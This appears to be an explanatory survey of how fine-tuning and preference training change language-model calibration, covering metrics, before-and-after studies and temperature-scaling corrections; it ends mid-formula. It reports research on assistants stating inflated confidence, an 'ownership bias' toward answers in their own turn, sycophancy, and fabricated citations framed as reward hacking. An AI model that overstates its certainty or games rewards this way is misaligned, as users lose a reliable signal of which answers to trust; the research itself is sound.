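# How domain fine-tuning and preference training change the calibration of language models

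## What calibration means and which training stages can change it

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated language model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same set of answers, and underconfident if its confidence falls short. Many of the tools for measuring calibration come from weather forecasting, where it should rain about 70% of the time when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain.

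A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but makes a poor assistant, so they train it further on example conversations, on people's judgements of which answers are better, and sometimes on the literature and cases of one field, such as medicine or law. Each round of training can change both how often the model is right and how confident it is, but the two don't necessarily change together.

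Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence tracks correctness, so lower confidence warns users about the remaining 10%. The other is as confident in its errors as in its right answers, so users get no such warning.

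### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Researchers cannot check this at every value of p with a finite number of answers, so they group answers with similar confidence into bins, often ten of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may be based on only a few answers.

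Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so an ECE of 0.10 can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of the two.

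The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability of being right. Some papers sum the squared error over all the answer options, while others score only the chosen answer, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

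AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their level.

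### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 69%, and its average confidence is 78%.

In the upper group, accuracy is 75% at 90% confidence, a gap of 15 points. In the lower group, accuracy is 60%, which matches the confidence. ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, the 45 right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the 15 wrong ones 0.81 each, while the 24 right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones 0.36 each. These sum to 22.2, so the mean over the 100 answers is 0.222. For AUROC, there are 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and the two tie in 1,059. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58.

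The table sets this model beside three others that give the same answers and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Confidence on the 60 answers | Confidence on the 40 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% | 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 60% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.30 | 0.301 | 0.58 |

The model that outputs 69% every time has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a constant predictor of this kind to argue that calibration is not a sufficient criterion. AUROC detects this problem, but it is the same 0.58 for the model in the last row, which is nearly certain of every answer and wrong almost a third of the time.

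It may seem odd that the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, prefers the uninformative model to the original. The reason lies in a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and that Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it grows as confidence sorts the answers better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the confidences. For the original model the three terms are 0.0135, 0.0054 and 0.2139. Its overconfidence adds more to the score than its resolution subtracts, so it does worse than the constant predictor,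 for which both terms are zero. Relabeling the 90% answers as 75% brings reliability to zero and leaves resolution unchanged, as the third row of the table shows. Simple corrections such as temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, also rely on being able to improve reliability without losing resolution.

Calibration error can thus fall while discrimination gets worse. Resin (2026) therefore argues in *Calibration in Context* that researchers should report miscalibration and discrimination together, as parts of one overall score, and should not treat calibration error as the main result.

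ECE also depends on how the answers are binned and on the mix of questions. If 30 of the 40 answers at 60% confidence had been right, the model would be 15 points underconfident in that group and 15 points overconfident in the other, for an ECE of 0.15. With all 100 answers in a single bin, these errors would nearly cancel and the ECE would be 0.03. Errors can also cancel across subjects. If half of the 100 questions concern cardiology, where the model gets 45 of 50 right, and half concern dermatology, where it gets 24 of 50 right, a constant confidence of 69% is perfectly calibrated over the whole test but 21 points too low in cardiology and 21 points too high in dermatology. A good score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence of calibration in any one speciality.

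The weakness that matters most for comparing a model before and after training is that ECE moves when accuracy moves. Let further training correct nine of the answers that the original model gave at 90%, so that 54 of the 60 are right. ECE drops from 0.09 to zero, although no confidence has changed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out the simplest case, a model that attaches the same confidence q to every answer and has accuracy a:

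ECE = |a − q| and Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If q stays at 90% while accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17. Users benefit because 90% is now closer to the true accuracy, but the lower scores are not evidence that training made the confidence more sensitive to error. This distinction matters for specialist models because their training is usually meant to raise accuracy in the field. Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, or reweighting one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's.

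### Three places to read confidence

All these formulas require a confidence value, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the methods that need no extra training by whether they use probabilities, consistency or the model's own words.

Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, or to the option letter in a multiple-choice test. A written answer consists of several tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Both measures apply to one particular wording, so if a model splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each phrase has a lower probability than the diagnosis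 itself. The probability also depends on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) explains that the same answer has one probability after a bare question and another after the prompt that produced it. In a variant of this measure, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the probabilities of those two words.

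Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase, such as "fairly sure", that a model generates when asked how confident it is. Most chat assistant users see only this kind of confidence. It is generated like any other text, and standard training contains no term that ties it to the model's accuracy, but developers can add one. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a loss that applies a proper scoring rule to the model's probabilities over a set of confidence tokens, so that an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right should come with "67%".

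To measure agreement among repeated samples, we ask the model the same question many times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If 12 of 16 replies give the same diagnosis, in whatever wording, the confidence in that diagnosis is 75%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related measure, semantic entropy, which groups the replies by meaning and computes how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Grouping prevents synonyms from counting as different answers, but it requires many more runs and a second judgement about which replies mean the same thing.

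Matta and colleagues distinguish how often a model produces an answer, which reflects randomness in text generation, from how strongly it believes the answer is right, which reflects uncertainty about the world. The two need not be equal, but users of sampling methods assume they are and seldom say so. A model trained to reply in a uniform way could repeat one answer 16 times without having better grounds for it.

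A training stage may distort one of these confidence signals but not another, so a claim that training "harmed calibration" is incomplete unless it specifies which one the researchers measured.

### What each training stage optimises

Pretraining comes first. The model reads text and predicts each token from those before it, and training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected value of such a loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. What they match is the distribution of text, which is not the same thing as the truth of the answers that the text contains.

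Continued pretraining keeps this loss but changes the training data, which for a medical model might be journal articles, textbooks and clinical notes. The method is also used outside specialist fields. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on an open Swiss model family, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used it to extend text-only models to images and audio.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of a prompt x and a good reply y. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write its loss as the average of

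−log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the reply. This is again a loss on predicted tokens, but the target is now a much smaller set of demonstrations for the model to imitate. With general requests and replies the procedure goes by the name of instruction tuning, and it turns a base model into an assistant. With examination questions or case reports from one profession it is a form of domain fine-tuning, a term that also covers continued pretraining on the field's texts. Many specialist models go through both.

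Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the model reply with a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start from a model that can already follow requests. They then collect judgements of which of two answers people prefer and train a reward model on them. In the usual form, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. In the last step the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise

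E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the answers that the model now produces. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model puts high probability on answers that were unlikely under π₀. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty. Without it, training could push the model towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The reward represents what people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer if it sounds more confident than the correct one.

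Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of judgements without a separate reward model or fresh answers. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, its loss is

−log σ(β × [log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]).

The loss uses the ratio of each answer's probability to its probability under the starting model, and it falls as this ratio rises for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The starting model and β together limit how far training moves the model, as the explicit penalty does in RLHF. This report uses "preference training" for both methods.

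Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also has the model write its own answers, but a program assigns the reward, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose this method because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous automatic check, so they could avoid using a reward model and the noise it introduces. In the basic version, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model had good grounds for it or guessed.

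Developers apply the training stages in different orders. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Xu and colleagues placed DPO after the reinforcement learning stage. Both groups released the model as it stood after the separate stages. Research on calibration depends on such releases, because researchers can attribute a change to a stage only by comparing successive versions of the same model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, notes that closed commercial models come without a base version, so the effects of training cannot be separated from other differences between models.

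### Three views of the effect

Researchers disagree about how this training affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that instruction tuning and RLHF damage it, even where accuracy improves. Others hold that models retain the information about which answers are likely to be right, but that users must rescale the confidence or read it from a different signal. A third view is that fine-tuning improves calibration when its data and objective suit that purpose.

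## The case that post-training damages calibration

On this view, post-training is why assistants are not close to calibrated even though their base models are. Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining: instruction tuning, preference training and, more recently, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The best evidence comes from measuring the same model's calibration before and after post-training.

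### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early measurement of this kind that is still cited. OpenAI ran the base model and the post-trained model on a subset of MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. It then drew a reliability diagram for each model from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. The post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as high.

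A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the worse calibration. The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the professional and academic exams OpenAI gave them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the post-trained model did much better.

An ECE of 0.074 seems to be a large error for the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI scored all four options for each question, which gives a lower ECE than scoring only the chosen option. Suppose a model always puts 100% on its choice and is right on 70% of the questions. If we score only its choices, its ECE is 0.30. If we score every option, a quarter of the entries are choices at 100%, with a gap of 0.30, and the other three quarters are rejected options at 0%, of which 10% are in fact right. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15. The base version of GPT-4 got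 86.4% of MMLU right, and a model with that accuracy and total certainty in every choice would have a four-option ECE of about 0.068. The comparison with 0.074 is rough, because the subset OpenAI used may have been harder than the full test.

The plots cannot show which part of post-training damaged calibration. OpenAI disclosed that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF and used GPT-4 classifiers to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The second plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. OpenAI withheld other details of the training method and data. Any part of this training could have changed the model's probabilities, and another developer's pipeline might have changed them differently.

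GPT-4's answer probabilities were still informative in at least one specialist field. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested the model on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96%, 93% were right. Among GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability, only 55% were right. Overconfidence can therefore differ widely between assistants, from 3 points in GPT-4 to about 41 in GPT-3.5. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it isn't evidence about the effect of post-training.

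### Six open models, three versions each

Some developers publish the parameters of both the base model and the assistant, so outside researchers can repeat OpenAI's comparison on other pipelines. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats it on six models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Its term for the assistants, "instruction-tuned", covers all of post-training, which is usually supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF.

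Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wanted to separate two possible causes of overconfidence. Post-training changes the model's parameters, but it often also introduces a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. According to them, earlier studies had tested assistants only in this layout, so the overconfidence might have come from the layout rather than the training.

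The researchers therefore tested each model on MMLU in three ways. They gave the base model a plain-text prompt with the question, the options and the word "Answer:", and recorded the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. They gave the post-trained model the same prompt, and then gave it the question as a user message, with "Answer:" already at the start of its reply.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained, chat | Brier, base | Brier, chat |
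|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.245 |
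| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.232 |

ECE was higher after post-training in all six models, and higher still with the chat template. Training accounts for 0.131 of the average increase of 0.158, and the template for the other 0.027. This split is imperfect because plain text is an unusual input for a model trained on conversations, but the template is unlikely to be the main cause, since most of the increase appears without it.

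Accuracy rose by almost five points on average, which by itself should lower both ECE and the Brier score for an overconfident model. Both rose instead, so the accuracy gain cannot explain the increases and probably made them smaller.

The Brier score reported for Gemma 3 4B, 0.416, is too high for the method Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe. They write that these scores, like OpenAI's, use the probabilities of all four options, but at 58% accuracy, a squared error averaged over four options cannot exceed about 0.36. The numbers make sense if they cover only the chosen answer. In that case, the comparison between the three variants is still valid, but these ECEs are not comparable to GPT-4's 0.074.

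On this reading, some of the models became almost completely certain of their answers. A model that assigns 100% probability to every answer it chooses has an ECE equal to its error rate. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B gets 42% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.42, while Gemma 3 27B gets 26% wrong and has an ECE of 0.25. Both must have assigned nearly 100% to almost every answer they chose. Llama 3.1 70B gets 21% wrong and has an ECE of 0.11, about half its error rate.

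The damage also varies with model size. Within each family, the larger model's ECE rose at most about half as much as the smaller model's. This is partly because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, so high confidence adds less to its ECE. The difference is still a reason not to apply the average of 0.158 to much larger models.

### Stated confidence and the own-answer effect

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, using three methods: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They converted the phrases into evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

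They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was in that option. This is a better test of whether confidence drops when the answer is wrong than asking only about the model's preferred answer. It also changes the scale of the scores. Only a quarter of the presented answers are right, so a model that always reports 100% has an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B, giving percentages in the chat format, reached 0.71, which corresponds to an average confidence of about 96% when three out of four answers were wrong.

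The base model had a lower ECE than the post-trained model in all 18 comparisons (six models, three methods), with or without the chat template. This supports the view that post-training damages more than the calibration of answer probabilities. It is in tension with earlier findings that assistants' stated confidence is better calibrated than their answer probabilities, although a test that covers all four options is much stricter than one that covers only the chosen answer.

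In the chat version of these tests, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it. When the researchers moved the same answer into the user's message, confidence fell in every model and with every method. The average drop was 16 points with P(True), 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. Qwen3 30B had the largest drop, 46 points with phrases, while Llama 3.1 70B's drop with phrases was less than 3 points.

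The table gives the average ECE over the six models. Every figure covers all four options, so the figures can be compared with each other but not with those in the previous table.

| Method | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | Post-trained, answer in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
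| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference an ownership bias. They point out that sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. They attribute the bias to the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reasons to produce. The experiment shows that framing has an effect, but it does not test this explanation directly. The researchers supplied the answers themselves, so in the multiple-choice test the model would not have picked at least three of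 the four "own" answers. The wording also differs slightly, with one prompt asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

The effect also appears outside multiple choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, confidence was 10 to 20 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method. The difference was 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA and 8 to 20 on MMLU questions without the list of options. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, also showed the effect on MMLU. Its confidence was 8 points higher with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with phrases, and its ECE rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The effect is therefore not limited to small open models, though the test doesn't show what post-training did to GPT-5.2 because it includes no base version.

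The last column of the table contains evidence both for and against the argument that post-training damages calibration. Moving the answer requires no retraining and removes much of the error seen in the chat format. With phrases, the post-trained models do better than the base models. Some of the apparent damage in ordinary use therefore depends on how one asks. With P(True), however, the post-trained models still have about twice the ECE of the base models after the move. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the trick as a mitigation that leaves the causes in place.

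The first column is a problem for any simple version of the view. Base models are poorly calibrated when they give percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39. The claim that they are close to calibrated applies to the probabilities they assign to answers, not to the confidence they state when asked.

### How much of this is due to post-training as such

All these comparisons treat post-training as a single step, though a developer may have changed the data, the objective and the prompt format several times between releasing a base model and releasing its assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "fundamentally harms calibration", but their evidence covers the whole sequence. It cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of the preference training that usually follows.

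*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates these two steps in a smaller experiment. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and one with the same fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version is significantly miscalibrated, while the other two are better calibrated. The paper argues that this is because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, and DPO does not. The experiment covers only one family of models with 7 billion parameters, and other instruction data could give a different result. But if the pattern is general, any damage that post-training does to calibration comes mostly from preference training.

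The same paper also supports the claim that base models start out calibrated. It measures semantic calibration, which concerns confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. Base models were well calibrated whether they answered in full sentences or more briefly, as long as they did not reason step by step first. Model size made no significant difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. These results show that the good calibration of base models is not limited to choosing option letters in multiple-choice questions.

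The evidence on the assistants is narrower. Most of it comes from multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used open questions to test the own-answer effect, but did not use them to compare base models with assistants. They also left out tasks without a clear right answer, such as advice or long reports, where confidence is hard to define. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters.

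They also report ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, so it is unclear whether post-training also harms discrimination or only shifts the level of confidence, which a simple correction could fix. When the researchers plotted stated confidence separately for right and wrong answers, they generally saw no clear difference between the two distributions, which suggests that stated confidence discriminates poorly. It remains unclear whether post-training harms discrimination in answer probabilities.

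### What developers report

Developers could settle much of this, since they have every intermediate version of their models, but they largely stopped publishing calibration figures after GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Olmo 3. All nine give results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reports calibration. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases.

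Developers could produce the missing calibration figures with little extra work. Most of the benchmarks in those nine reports use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, so each answer is already marked right or wrong, and developers would only have to add a confidence value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission to convention. They propose that leaderboards add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in method.

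They also see the lack of calibration reporting as part of the cause. Developers train towards the scores they track, so a stage that raises accuracy but damages calibration looks like progress if they record only accuracy. The errors can then spread, because developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade their answers. An overconfident model's mistakes come with no sign that they might be wrong. This part of the case rests on argument, since their paper contains no experiments of its own.

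More recent documentation devotes sections to factual errors but not to calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a chapter on hallucinations with a single evaluation, which uses cases that users had flagged. None of the section titles in its chapters on safety, robustness, health, alignment and monitorability mentions calibration. The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, lists the same single evaluation. Such tests can show that a model makes fewer mistakes, but OpenAI would also have to record the model's confidence to learn whether it drops when the model is wrong.

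## The case that the confidence survives and must be read differently

Most of the evidence that post-training damages calibration rests on treating the probability that a model gives an answer as its confidence that the answer is right. Some researchers reject this reading, arguing that an assistant can have good information about which answers are likely to be right and still assign extreme probabilities to its answers, because answering well and reporting uncertainty are different tasks.

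Suppose a model has to choose between A and B, and is 70% sure of A. If it always answers A, it can expect to score 70%. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. More generally, if A is right with probability p and the model answers A with frequency q, its expected accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

If an answer has a more than 50% chance of being right, a model maximizes its expected accuracy by giving that answer every time, whether the chance is 55% or 95%. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes answer probabilities towards the extremes, even on questions where the model has little information.

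*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes estimating a distribution, where probabilities should match frequencies in some source, from predicting a response, where the model should return the single best output. In one of its examples, a model continuing the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" the probability with which writers use it there, but a model asked which word is most likely to come next should answer "are" almost every time. The paper therefore calls it a "category error" to treat an assistant's high answer probabilities as a calibration failure. It recommends asking the model for the probability itself. If the probability is 70%, then "70%" is the accurate response, so answering well no longer conflicts with reporting uncertainty.

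Base models' answer probabilities roughly match their accuracy even on exam questions. This does not necessarily contradict Wagner and Abend, who allow that the frequency of statements can match the frequency of facts when writers know the outcome and report it faithfully. Exam questions in the training text probably come with the right answer most of the time, so a base model that predicts the text well would also give calibrated probabilities.

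The argument is about what training should produce and doesn't establish that information about the model's confidence survives. If post-training only makes the probabilities more extreme, users can make them less extreme again. If it puts 100% on every best guess, a 55% belief and a 95% belief look the same, and users need another signal, such as stated confidence, to tell them apart. Researchers have tried both approaches.

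### Rescaling with one number

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks, is the simplest way to shrink the probabilities. A model produces a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each option i. It normally turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T:

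pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose the T that minimises the sum of −log p(right answer) over held-out questions with known answers, then apply it to new questions.

If four options have scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 94%, 5%, 1% and 0.2% at T = 1, and 65%, 20%, 9% and 6% at T = 2.5. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model picks the same answer and its accuracy stays the same.

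However, temperature scaling can change which questions the model is more confident about. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on one question and 10% to each of the other three options. On another question, it gives two options 60% and 40%, and almost nothing to the rest. At T = 2.5, the top answers get about 42% and 54%, so the model is now less confident on the first question than on the second. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly, but it adds no information about which answers are right.

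Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave early evidence that this correction works after RLHF. They mainly studied Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. In what they called a quick experiment, they also tested assistants trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These assistants looked badly miscalibrated, but the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

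An idealised calculation shows why one number might be enough. Take the RLHF objective, reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, and let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the starting model gives A the correct probability p, the best trained model has log-odds of

log(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1) / β.

With β = 0.1, starting probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90% become 92%, 99% and more than 99.99%. Dividing the log-odds by 5.5 gives 61%, 71% and 86%, close to the starting values. The drift penalty keeps the probabilities from reaching 100%, so the differences between questions survive, though compressed. Real training may not reach this optimum, and it often rewards what people prefer, which isn't always correct.

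### A recent test on medical questions

Mariya (November 2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested temperature scaling on medical exam questions. Two small assistants released in 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat (an Arabic-centred model built on Llama 2), answered 2,816 multiple-choice questions in English and 4,927 in Arabic. Mariya fitted the temperature on a random half of each set, measured ECE on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 splits.

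| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 8.7 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 10.9 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 3.4 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 5.7 | 0.579 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. Before scaling, Qwen gave more than 99% confidence on 69% of the English questions and got only 66% of those right. All four unscaled Brier scores were also worse than those of a model that gives every option the same probability.

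The corrected confidence was useful for Qwen in English. When the model answered only the fifth of the questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%, so its near-certain probabilities still held information about which answers were right. The corrected confidence was less useful for Jais in Arabic. After scaling, 98% of Jais's answers had a confidence close to the 25% to 35% range, not far from chance. Its confidence was nearly constant, with a low ECE but little indication of which answers to trust. When Jais answered only the fifth of the questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell only from 69% to 54%.

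The study therefore supports the view that overconfidence is often a problem of scale, but it also shows that confidence can be of little use even after its scale is corrected. It doesn't test what post-training did to either model, because it includes no base versions. The difference between languages may also be due to the questions, since the two sets differ in subject and difficulty.

### Correcting a model with its base version

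Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, which can be scarce in a specialist field. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, had only five examples per task. With so few, ordinary temperature scaling worked poorly on the assistant Llama 2 Chat 70B and made calibration worse on some tasks. They instead chose the temperature that brought the assistant's probabilities closest, in KL divergence, to those of its base model. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved calibration on every task.

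The method works poorly when the two models have different top answers. Suppose the base model's top answer is B and the assistant's is A. No temperature can make B the assistant's top answer, so the fit can only flatten the assistant's probabilities. With enough of these questions, the fitted temperature is too high and the assistant becomes underconfident on the rest. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) prevent these disagreements from raising the temperature. Their method lowered average ECE by up to 15 percentage points on common benchmarks, in tests that included commercial models such as GPT-4o.

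Ignoring the disagreements also discards evidence about them. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that adding some of them back at a moderate weight can improve calibration, but the benefit shrinks as they approach full weight.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiCal*, instead fit a separate temperature for the questions on which the models disagree. They treat the two models' answers as a list of candidates and estimate the assistant's chance of being right as

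P(one of the two is right) × P(the assistant is right, given that one of them is).

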